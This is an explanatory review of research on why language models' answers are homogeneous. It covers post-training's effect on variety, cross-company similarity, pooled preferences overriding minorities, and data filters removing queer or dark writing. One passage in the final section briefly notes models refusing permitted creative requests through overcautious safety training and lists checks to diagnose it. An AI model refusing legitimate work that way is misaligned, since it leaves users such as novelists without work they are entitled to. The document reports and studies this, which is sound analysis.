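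As a remedy, Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing the example answers from more models, but Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse examples would directly solve the problem. Neither study properly tests whether greater diversity would help, because the two Olmo lines differ in more than the number of sources and Fortier's team changed only a few examples at a time.

Judging by the averages in both studies, preference tuning removed between about a tenth and a little over a third of the variety left after supervised fine-tuning. It is therefore a cause of homogenisation, but probably not the main one in stories. But those figures don't measure the effect of human approval, because much of the preference data came from machines. Olmo 3's preference pairs came largely from pairing a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and GPT models judged some of the others.

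Training for approval can also affect a model before its own preference tuning. The example answers for Olmo's supervised fine-tuning came from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4, which had already been through post-training. If approval training had reduced the variety of those models' answers, Olmo could lose variety by imitating them, and the loss would appear during supervised fine-tuning. Separating the effects of supervised fine-tuning and approval training would require example answers written by people, followed by preference tuning on people's choices, with variety measured at each step.

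The summary experiment by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to this. They found a large loss of variety at the preference stage. But their contractors judged summaries against a list of criteria, so some of the lost variety may have been summaries that failed those criteria.

### Did training remove good answers or bad ones?

On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could measure how much variety was lost among correct answers alone. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, training mainly removed mistakes. The average distance between the base model's answers was 0.41 overall and 0.12 among correct ones. For the final Instruct model, both figures were 0.09. The drop among correct programs was less than a tenth of the overall drop, so few users would miss most of the lost variety.

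On maths problems, 57–64% of the loss of variety was among correct answers. The share was highest, at 83%, for instructions with a checkable requirement, such as a length limit. These tasks are also the most like ordinary writing, since many different texts can meet the requirement.

Training can even make a good answer harder to find. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and all the models scored poorly on it. The base model gave a correct answer at least once in 16 tries on 28.5% of the questions, while the final Think and Instruct models did so on 19–20%. Taking the most common of the 16 answers didn't help, because the answers tended to repeat the misconception.

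The number of kinds of story fell from 6.9 to 2.6, but it is unclear how much of that fall was a loss of stories worth reading. A base model may stray from the prompt or become incoherent halfway through, and each such failure can count as another kind of story. Earlier work by Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models can produce more variety than base models once quality is taken into account.

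## Do different companies' models give the same answers?

People who find one model repetitive can try another, but this adds variety only if the models give different answers. Suppose the ten writers who need a metaphor for memory split 4/3/3 between three companies' models, and each model gives all its users the same metaphor. The writers end up with three metaphors, an effective number of almost 3, if the models' metaphors differ, but with only one if all three models give the attic.

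### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that switching models doesn't help much. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests people had made to a chatbot, and tested more than 70 models. For 100 of the requests, they took 50 answers from each model, using settings that let its answers vary, and measured the similarity between the answers' embeddings.

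When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 for 79% of requests. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. The average was 0.81 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which comes from a Chinese company.

Some answers shared wording. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a description of a range of iPhone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models also produced the same motto for a self-help page, but both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so that match isn't evidence that different companies' models give the same answers.

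In their most famous example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional map and wrote that the answers "form just two primary clusters", one about a river and the other about a weaver.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. In such a pair, one answer might be a blurb for an invented religion and the other an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. These have almost nothing in common, so any two answers to the same request will look alike by comparison.

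Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used Jiang's own data to find pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8, depending on the method used to sort answers by idea.

This weakens the evidence on different companies more than the evidence on single models. The lowest average similarity between two models was 0.71, about the level for two answers with different ideas, so the least similar models may often have given different ideas. But even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

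The finding that models often compare time to a river also holds up without embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had another AI model list the images in each. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 90.2% of the 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 openly released models. The weaver, supposedly the second cluster, appeared in only 13.6% of the new answers and 3.3% of the shared ones.

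The answers contain one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones, rather than the "two clusters" originally described. The rarer metaphors hardly make the models look more varied, because many of them come from answers that offered several. Among the 617 new answers that committed to one metaphor, 85% chose the river, and the effective number of images was 1.9. Time makes the case for convergence look stronger than most topics would, though, because it was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

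By October 2026 Jiang and colleagues had revised their wording. They now describe "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" and say the pairs of answers to different requests are only a reference for the scale. They had earlier argued that the remedy must come from training, but now call changes made when the models are used "an important part of the solution". This fits Schaeffer's finding that rewording the prompt raised measured variety.

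Neither team compared the models with people. People have likened time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so human writers might favour that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions and didn't use them.

### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett had already run such a comparison on standard creativity tests in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025). They tested 22 models and 102 people, and based their main results on seven models, each from a different developer. In one test, respondents list unusual uses for an object such as a fork. In another, they are given a starting word and write a chain of 20 more, each prompted by the last. In the third, they name ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. The table shows the average distance between two respondents' answers.

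| Test | Two models | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chain | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were about as original as people's when scored one at a time. A shared writing style doesn't fully explain the gap in variety, because when Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the models' answers were still closer together than people's (0.708 against 0.850). Five versions of Meta's Llama were hardly more alike than models from unrelated companies, with average distances of 0.441 and 0.445.

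These were models from 2024 doing short exercises. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 models and from human volunteers to 390 ordinary chatbot requests in 13 languages, using the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues. Average similarity was 0.857 for two answers from the same model, 0.750 for answers from two different models, and 0.657 for answers from two people. By this measure, switching models closes slightly more than half of the gap in similarity between one model's answers and different people's answers.

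That estimate is rough. The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which gave them more room to overlap. Davey and colleagues found that cutting the answers to 500 characters barely changed the gap between a single model and people, but they didn't repeat the check for pairs of models. They also had only about three human answers per request. In Basque, people's answers were more alike than answers from different models, but the models handle Basque badly, and some of the apparent variety came from small models writing nonsense.

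Readers also found different models' stories more similar to each other than to people's stories. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) gave ten models 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction and collected popular stories that people had written for the same prompts. Readers then saw one story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story came from a model, and the choice was between another model's story and a person's, they chose the other model's 91% of the time.

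The readers judged only 28 such sets, so Thennal D K and Hatzel also used an automatic method that agreed with readers 82% of the time. By this method, a model's story was closer to a person's story than to another model's in only 9% to 17% of comparisons, depending on the model.

More surprisingly, when the first story came from a person, the method matched it with a model's story 69% of the time and with another person's only 31%. This could happen if models write near the middle of the human range. On a line from 0 to 10, for example, two people's stories at 1 and 9 are eight steps apart, but a model's story at 5 is only four steps from each. Readers could then find every model story reasonably familiar, even though the models together cover much less of the range than people do.

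### Naming a tree

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the dispute about embeddings by counting exact matches. Parikh asked 105 models from more than 20 developers to name one thing in each of 96 categories, repeating each request eight times per model. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for a tree, and "hammer" made up 95% for a tool. In 28 of the categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Even when asked just to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

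Parikh compared 20 of the categories with the first answers that American students had given in an earlier psychological study. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of the students named oak as their first tree. Because each student counted once, Parikh also counted one answer per model in the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

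Models that avoided the most popular answer still tended to agree with one another. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants is drawing "three samples from nearly the same distribution".

"Oak" is an obvious and reasonable answer to a request to name a tree in one word. Agreement on such requests doesn't prove that models would write similar short stories. The students were also a narrow group. Two-thirds of them named the United States when asked for a country, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others.

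The choice of model also matters somewhat. When prompted for a cheese, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave gouda all eight times, while most models' answer was cheddar. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the most unusual, with 32% of its answers given by no other model. In general, the models with the lightest post-training differed most from the rest, and the big companies' main assistants differed least. People who use only the popular assistants will therefore gain the least variety by switching between them.

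### Similar ideas in different words

Switching models does change the style of the answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures. It used a scale that runs from how much one model's answers to the same request differ to how much answers drawn at random from all the requests differ. Switching models moved the answers about two-thirds of the way along this scale when measured by overlap in exact wording, but only about a tenth of the way when measured by embeddings. Models also had distinctive ways of opening and closing an answer.

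A user who wants a differently worded email can get one from another company's model, but has less reason to expect a different idea.

It is also unclear whether companies' models are growing more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses test, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on Jiang's requests. Qiu and colleagues also found that embeddings grew 10% closer between 2024 and 2026, but when they matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance between models rose by 9.6%.

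The sentence-level measure deserves more weight because it matched human judgements of meaning more closely in a test by Qiu and colleagues (a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for embeddings). The results may mean that models increasingly agree on the gist of an answer and differ in the details. But the trend Qiu and colleagues found is based on only 15 openly released models, so it may not hold for the most popular assistants.

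### Why the models agree

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists the usual explanations. Companies train their base models on overlapping collections of web text, such as the public archive Common Crawl, and then post-train them in similar ways. Jiang and colleagues add that models may learn from one another's output.

Shared training text probably explains part of the agreement. Base models seem to learn from it which answer is typical. When Parikh gave them about six leading candidates per category, they ranked the overall winner first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Models don't simply repeat the most common word. They almost never chose "potato" as their vegetable, although it is a more common word than "carrot". Parikh calculated that a model choosing answers in proportion to word frequency would give the top answer 12% of the time, but the actual figure was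 63%.

Post-training can make models that share such a leaning agree much more often, even if the companies never use the same raters. In the earlier example of typicality bias, training changed the shares of three story endings from 50%, 30% and 20% to 78%, 17% and 5%. If two companies' models both changed this way, the chance that a story from each had the same ending would rise from 38% (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) to 64%.

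But some habits that the models share are too rare in ordinary text for this to explain them. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) for 20,000 stories, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." Just over half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and 88% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "clockmaker". "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in recent published novels, and it was rare in web fiction too.

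Hamilton and Mimno could search the post-training data only for Ai2's Olmo 3. At least one of the 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for preference tuning and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. The rising share suggests that the later stages matter, but the supervised fine-tuning set was so much larger that it contained more than two-thirds of the stories with these words. Hamilton and Mimno do not settle on a cause.

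Training on other models' output could spread such habits between companies, and Olmo's example answers came partly from DeepSeek and OpenAI models. Olmo's use of "serendipity" is consistent with this. An Olmo base model never produced the word in 199 tries at picking a word, but after supervised fine-tuning it did so 14% of the time. Preference tuning then cut the share to 7%, so approval can't have introduced the word. But nobody has directly tested whether habits spread this way by training otherwise identical models with and without a rival's output.

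Qiu and colleagues provide the best evidence that approval training itself makes separate models agree. They compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 after each stage of training and found that the average distance between the two models' answers fell by about a third, from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference tuning. But Ai2 developed both training recipes, so the models may have become more alike because they learned from similar preference data, not because different groups of raters have similar tastes.

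Preference tuning also had little effect on Parikh's one-word answers. The share that matched the overall favourite rose from 54% to 58% in the larger Olmo model and fell from 22% to 19% in Tülu. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release copies of their models from each stage of training, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on the assistants that most people use.

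## Are minority perspectives averaged away?

When most companies' models give the same answer, people who would have preferred a different one gain little by switching models. Critics often say that approval training fails these people by "averaging" everyone's tastes, a slightly misleading word because most answers can't be blended. A cook can make a medium curry for people who like mild and people who like hot, but a half-rhymed poem may please neither raters who like rhyme nor those who like free verse. Training on their merged ratings will usually favour one kind of poem over the other.

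### How a small majority takes over

Pooled preferences are ratings from people with different tastes, merged as if they came from one person. Suppose 55% of raters always prefer answer A and 45% always prefer B. With enough comparisons, a reward model built on the Bradley–Terry formula scores A higher than B by ln(55/45), or about 0.20. The gap would be the same if every rater were nearly indifferent and picked A 55% of the time, so the scores don't show whether raters are firmly divided or nearly indifferent.

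Training then turns the gap into the odds that the model gives one answer rather than the other, following the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty. The table assumes that the model was equally likely to give either answer before training.

| β | A's share if 55% of raters prefer it | A's share if 51% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 69% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 88% |

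At β = 0.05, the answer that 45% of raters prefer makes up less than 2% of the model's answers.

However, reproducing the raters' split, as the model does at β = 1, isn't obviously better for users. Suppose users have the same tastes as the raters, and the model has no information about which answer each user prefers. A model that always gives A pleases 55% of them. A model that gives A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time pleases only 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, because it often gives users the answer they don't prefer. To please nearly everyone, a model needs information about what each user wants. The loss of B from the default answer therefore matters much less if people can still get B by asking. Whether they can depends on the model's steerability, which is its ability to take up a named perspective or style.

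Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for cases in which a tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. They attribute this more to the reference model, whose starting odds carry over into the tuned model, than to a small β. If the reference model gives answer A 99 times as often as answer B, and raters prefer B by four to one, the tuned model will still give A about 96% of the time, even at β = 1. This kind of collapse can suppress a majority preference as easily as a minority one, because it favors whatever the reference model already tended to write.

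Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small models and found that the reference model often put nearly all the probability on one answer in a pair, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The test probably exaggerates the loss of viewpoints, because it compares the probabilities of two exact texts. A model is far less likely to produce a particular long answer than a particular short one, even if both express the same opinion. Xiao and colleagues suggest length as a possible cause of the imbalance.

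### When a second choice wins

Pooling ratings of more than two answers differs from simple majority rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rating but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater was. It proves that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

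Suppose 55% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 45% prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B, 55% against C | 55% |
| B | 45% against A, 100% against C | 72.5% |
| C | 45% against A, 0% against B | 22.5% |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Here it favours the minority's first choice, which is also the majority's second, much as television networks once looked for programmes that few viewers would object to. But if raters had never seen C, A would have won. Pooling preferences can therefore let the majority dominate or produce a compromise, depending on which answers the raters compare.

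A comparison also leaves out how much the choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. If mentioning the grant made the advice one point less useful to 80% of students and 20 points more useful to the other 20%, it would raise average usefulness by 3.2 points but lose the comparison by 80 to 20.

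More ratings of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons that don't show who made them, even with unlimited data. They also don't recommend simply deferring to the people with the most extreme preferences, since that could be dangerous.

### How well reward models predict divided raters

Raters often disagree. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two early projects with trained raters. Most preference datasets contain only a few opinions on each answer, which makes it hard to tell a careless rating from a real difference in taste.

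Jiang and colleagues, who named the "Artificial Hivemind", collected far more human judgements. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, and 25 choose between two answers in each of 500 pairs. They compared the ratings with scores from six reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. The scores tracked the average human rating less well for the answers that divided people most, and for answers of similar overall quality. A reward model may therefore strongly favour one of two answers that people like about equally.

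Part of this drop would affect any predictor. Answers that divide raters tend to have middling averages, so there are smaller differences to predict. The most divisive groups of individually rated answers were also small, at 15 to 120 answers each. Predicting the average better would do little for minorities anyway, because an average doesn't show who should get which answer.

### Training a model towards one side

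Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether a model trained to favour one perspective can still express the opposite one when asked. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, which reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. One dimension runs from collectivism to individualism. Another concerns uncertainty, with questions such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary flexible.

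For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, then tested it on questions it hadn't seen. The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 over the 12 copies. A copy counted as recognising or following both sides on a question only if it succeeded with each.

| Share of unseen questions | Before | After one-sided fine-tuning | After extra training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
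| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognises which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

The fine-tuned copies kept giving the trained answer even when the prompt described the other perspective and told them to use it. The effect was about as strong on questions about work and family, which Dierking and colleagues had left out of the training. Usually the copy failed to identify which answer fitted the other perspective. The researchers found few cases in which it identified the right answer but did not give it.

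The last column suggests that the training hadn't erased the other perspective. After extra training only on matching answers to perspectives, the copies could be steered again and mostly kept their new default. A company could in principle choose a default and still let users override it.

Multiple-choice questions also make the loss look more complete than it was. When the copies answered in their own words, an AI judge rated how far each answer took the requested side, on a scale where 4 meant neutral and 7 meant fully. For the side opposed to the training, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the copies argued for that side more weakly but could still do it.

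These results come from supervised fine-tuning on a single value, with every example taking the same side. Dierking and colleagues say the experiment isn't meant to describe deployed models, whose training combines many goals and values. It shows what effects one-sided training can have, but doesn't measure how one-sided any company's training is.

They also tested pooling more directly, using reinforcement learning and simulated raters who disagreed. The raters favoured one side on 100%, 75% or 55% of the training questions. With the weakest KL penalty (β = 0.001), the tuned models took the majority's side by default on 92%, 93% and 70% of unseen questions respectively, so having a quarter of the ratings favour the other side made no visible difference. With a much stronger penalty (β = 0.2), all three figures were close to 50%.

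The 70% is lower than the calculation for a 55/45 split would suggest. Each training question had only one verdict, so the training data never showed a 55/45 split on the same question. The reward model had to infer the majority's general leaning from mixed examples, and it scored the majority's side higher on only about two-thirds of unseen questions. Even so, the tuned models chose that side considerably more often than the raters had.

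Training can also change a model's default well before the model loses the ability to be steered. When Dierking and colleagues applied direct preference optimisation to GPT-4.1 mini, the trained side became the default on almost every question at every penalty strength (β). At β = 2, the model could still recognise and follow both sides on more than 80% of questions. At β = 0.05, both figures fell below 25%.

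### Whose opinions models express

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early comparison of models' opinions with the public's. It uses questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. According to Gârbacea's summary in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), the models' opinions matched those of liberal, educated and Western people more closely than those of other groups. According to Xiao and colleagues, the models often put more than 99% of the probability on the dominant opinion.

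Those models are now several generations old. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three newer base models with their post-trained versions on 59 of Pew's questions about the economy. In one test, each model played a survey participant many times and answered in its own words, either with no stated background or as a member of one of six groups, such as Republicans, Protestants or people with high incomes. Another AI model sorted the answers into Pew's four options.

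The base models came closer to the real spread of opinion in every comparison. To match the survey, the larger Olmo base model would have to change about 27% of its answers, and its post-trained version about 43%. Even 27% is a poor result, because it is no better than spreading the answers equally over the four options, which requires no knowledge of public opinion. The base models did better on a second measure, which penalises near misses less than distant ones.

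Post-training exaggerated the differences between groups. The base models shrank these differences to about 70% of their real size, and the post-trained models roughly doubled them. A post-trained model playing a conservative gives the typical conservative answer too often, so a conservative who wants higher taxes on the rich would be rarer among its simulated people than among real ones. A model can therefore leave out people who disagree with their own group even when it represents that group by name.

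Post-trained models usually did better when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked them to estimate the percentages directly. The error fell from 22% to 19% for the larger Olmo model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only this way, had the lowest error at 14%. A model can evidently estimate that a third of people hold a view and still almost never express that view in its own answers. As in the experiment on cultural values, post-training seems to affect what a model expresses more than the information it contains. But the Pew survey dates from 2019 and covers only economics, and the comparison doesn't separate preference tuning from the other stages of post-training.

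### Indian and American writers

A model's leanings can also affect what people write themselves. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words as they typed, and could accept each one with a single key.

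The suggestions raised the average similarity between Indian and American texts from 0.48 to 0.54. A program trained to guess a writer's country from the text was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without suggestions and 83.5% for texts written with them. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Emails about leave don't mention favourite dishes or festivals, so the writers' style must have converged as well as their subjects.

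Agarwal and colleagues also compared what Indian participants wrote about the same festival. One participant, writing about Diwali without AI suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and honouring cows. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but filled out the text with "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would suit almost any holiday.

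The evidence that the suggestions changed what people wrote about is weak. The first festival GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas, yet 5 of 36 Indian participants with suggestions wrote about Christmas, compared with 3 of 24 without. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and three Indian participants with suggestions chose sushi, compared with none without. These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

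Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the suggestions pushed Indian writing towards Western styles. With suggestions, Indian texts moved closer to unassisted American ones, and American texts moved closer to unassisted Indian ones. The Indian shift was larger, but both were small. Suggested text also made up 53% of Indian participants' writing, compared with 42% for Americans, which may partly explain the difference. Texts from the same country became more alike too, as one would expect if everyone was moving towards GPT-4o's style. The significance tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although the texts come from only 118 people, so the results are less certain than the tests imply.

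GPT-4o did offer Indian suggestions when the text before the cursor already had an Indian context. This suggests the problem is more with its defaults than with its ability to adapt to context. But defaults matter more in autocomplete than in a chatbot, because users can't tell the tool who they are and often see a suggestion before they have written anything distinctive.

### Is the loss systematic?

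Being outvoted occasionally is different from losing systematically. Suppose a fifth of people dissent from the majority on each of ten matters of taste. If the dissenters are a random fifth each time, each person loses two of the ten on average and has about a one in ten million chance of losing all ten. If the same fifth dissents every time, those people lose all ten and everyone else loses none. Gârbacea makes the related point that one pooled model is wrong in several ways at once for people whose tastes in formality, detail and style are all unusual.

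Members of a cultural or political group tend to share many tastes, so the same people could plausibly lose out repeatedly. But averaging preferences is only one of at least four possible causes of such repeated losses.

Training text may contain too little by or about a group, in which case the problem should already appear in the base model. Some of it does, since the base models in the Pew comparison understated the differences between groups before any rater had judged their answers. GPT-4o's tendency to suggest Christmas could also come from English-language web text. Agarwal and colleagues had no base version of GPT-4o to compare it with, so their experiment can't show whether preference tuning contributed.

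The people who rate a model's responses may not represent its users. Gârbacea reports that current preference datasets come mostly from English-speaking, Western and educated populations. A view held by most of a model's users could therefore be a minority view among its raters. A company could reduce this problem by recruiting different raters.

Majority pooling would remain even if the raters matched the users perfectly, because the larger group would still win most comparisons. The mathematics shows how this can happen, and Dierking and colleagues confirm it in small models using simulated raters. How much it contributes to the behaviour of commercial assistants is unknown.

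A company may also choose a default deliberately, through written rules such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Such rules can exclude a view that many raters like or protect one that few of them hold. If a rule keeps a model from endorsing a minority opinion, making the ratings more representative won't change its answer.

Tuning can also make a model represent people better. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on the percentages of Americans who gave each answer to Pew questions. On questions it hadn't seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. Much of the original model's error came from misplaced certainty. Adjusting its confidence on each question, without changing which answer it ranked first, cut the distance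 to 0.11, but this method needs the survey results in advance. Fine-tuning also had hard-to-predict side effects, and a version trained on answers from the quiz show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

Jo trained the model to imitate a whole population rather than to win its approval. Ordinary post-training has had more mixed results. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but didn't do significantly better on two tests of social bias. Ryan, Held and Yang found in 2024 that post-training had improved models' abilities in several languages but created disparities between dialects of English.

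## Is dark, strange or experimental content filtered out?

A minority of readers like hopeless endings, explicit sex or prose that ignores grammar. A model may give them something tamer for at least four reasons. The developer may have removed such writing from the training data. Raters and reward models may have given it low scores. The company may have a written rule against it. Or the model may have a bland default that the user could override by asking.

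Suppose a novelist asks for a story about a boy who falls into a river, and the model has a stranger rescue him. A few checks can narrow down the cause:

- Ask again, adding that the boy drowns and nobody finds any comfort in it. If the model now writes that story well, the rescue was only a default.
- If the model refuses, look up the company's rules. If no rule covers the story, the refusal probably comes from overcautious safety training or a separate filter.
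- If the model accepts the instruction but still softens the ending, give the same opening to its base model. If the base model can write the drowning, post-training suppressed it. Scoring both endings with the reward model would help show whether approval was responsible.
- If the base model can't write it either, missing training data is a likely cause. Confirming that would take a second model trained on unfiltered text.

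The causes can overlap, because a company can enforce a written rule by filtering data or by training on ratings. Outsiders can't run the last two checks on most commercial assistants, since the companies keep the base models and reward models private.

### What data filters remove

Blocklists are an early and crude kind of filter. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes C4, a collection of web pages used to train many language models. Its makers discarded every page that contained any word on a "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which excluded short stories with a single listed word as well as pornography. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the C4 study as finding that such lists also removed sex education and non-pornographic writing by queer people.

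Researchers also tried "detoxification", which steers a trained model away from toxic text. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that detoxification made models worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. They traced the problem to accidental patterns in the data used to define toxicity. If abusive examples mention gay people more often than harmless ones, a model can learn to avoid the word "gay" instead of the abuse.

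Newer filters often screen for quality as well as harm. *Data Caricatures* (2025) lists 16 filters, including classifiers that measure how closely a page resembles approved sources and language models that rate its educational value. Experimental fiction might score poorly on either measure, but recent audits have mostly covered dialect, slang and mentions of social groups.

*SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, suggests that quality filters can matter more than toxicity filters. A small model trained on filtered text was worse at predicting slang terms whose example sentences had low quality scores, while toxicity scores made no significant difference. Quality filters also don't reliably make the data safer. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that quality filters left most of the toxic text in place, and that filters aimed at harmful text removed mentions of women more than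 those of any other group.

Stranisci and colleagues tested four filters on sentences from the Common Crawl web archive, along with three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harm. A list of sexual words used to build the C4 dataset flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Meta's Llama-Guard flagged 38.1% and 21.5%, respectively. These rates are high partly because the comparison included only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't show how often an ordinary sentence about transgender people would be filtered out.

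Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, including one that praised a lesbian and a drag queen as a story's most compelling characters. But the researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the filters may make fewer mistakes on ordinary text.

The filters also miss a lot. All four let through an advertisement for sex webcams. None of these audits tested whether filtering changes the stories a model can write. A model could still learn about violence and despair from the many pages and books that remain.

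### Stories that give away their endings

In 2024 Tian and colleagues compared human stories with stories written by models of the time, and found the models' stories uniformly positive and lacking in tension. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a writing tool, reports similar complaints from writers about clichés, a lack of subtext and "overly moralistic and predictable endings". It adds that newer models seem to be improving.

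*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured tension in newer models' stories by testing how early a reader could guess the ending. At many points in a story, a language model read the text so far and wrote 100 possible endings. A second model checked how many matched the real ending. More wrong guesses meant the ending was harder to predict. The table compares these results with scores from EQ-Bench, a popular creative-writing benchmark in which an AI judge marks stories out of 100.

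| Source of stories | Wrong guesses, whole story | Wrong guesses, last fifth | EQ-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 77% | 61% | 79 |
| Amateurs, selected | 69% | 31% | 61 |
| Amateurs, unselected | 66% | 38% | 46 |
| Leading models | 63% | 22% | 81–84 |

The difference is largest near the end, where nearly four out of five guesses about the models' stories were right. Yet the AI judge scored those stories above *The New Yorker*'s. None of the judge's 22 criteria directly measures tension, so a developer who used its scores as a reward would do little to encourage suspense.

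A language model may predict other models' stories more easily than people would, which could exaggerate the gap. Sui and colleagues had five experts rate the tension in six generated stories, and the ratings broadly agreed with the measure (a rank correlation of 0.66). With only six stories, though, a correlation this large could easily be due to chance.

Unpredictable stories also aren't necessarily dark or experimental, and a strange story can have a predictable ending. In Joy Williams's "The Fellow", someone staying at a writers' retreat disappears during a flood, and a dog starts talking. Only 40% of the guesses about its ending were wrong, fewer than for the average story written by a model, because it has very little plot. The measure still showed that the story was unusual, because the ending repeatedly became easier and then harder to guess.

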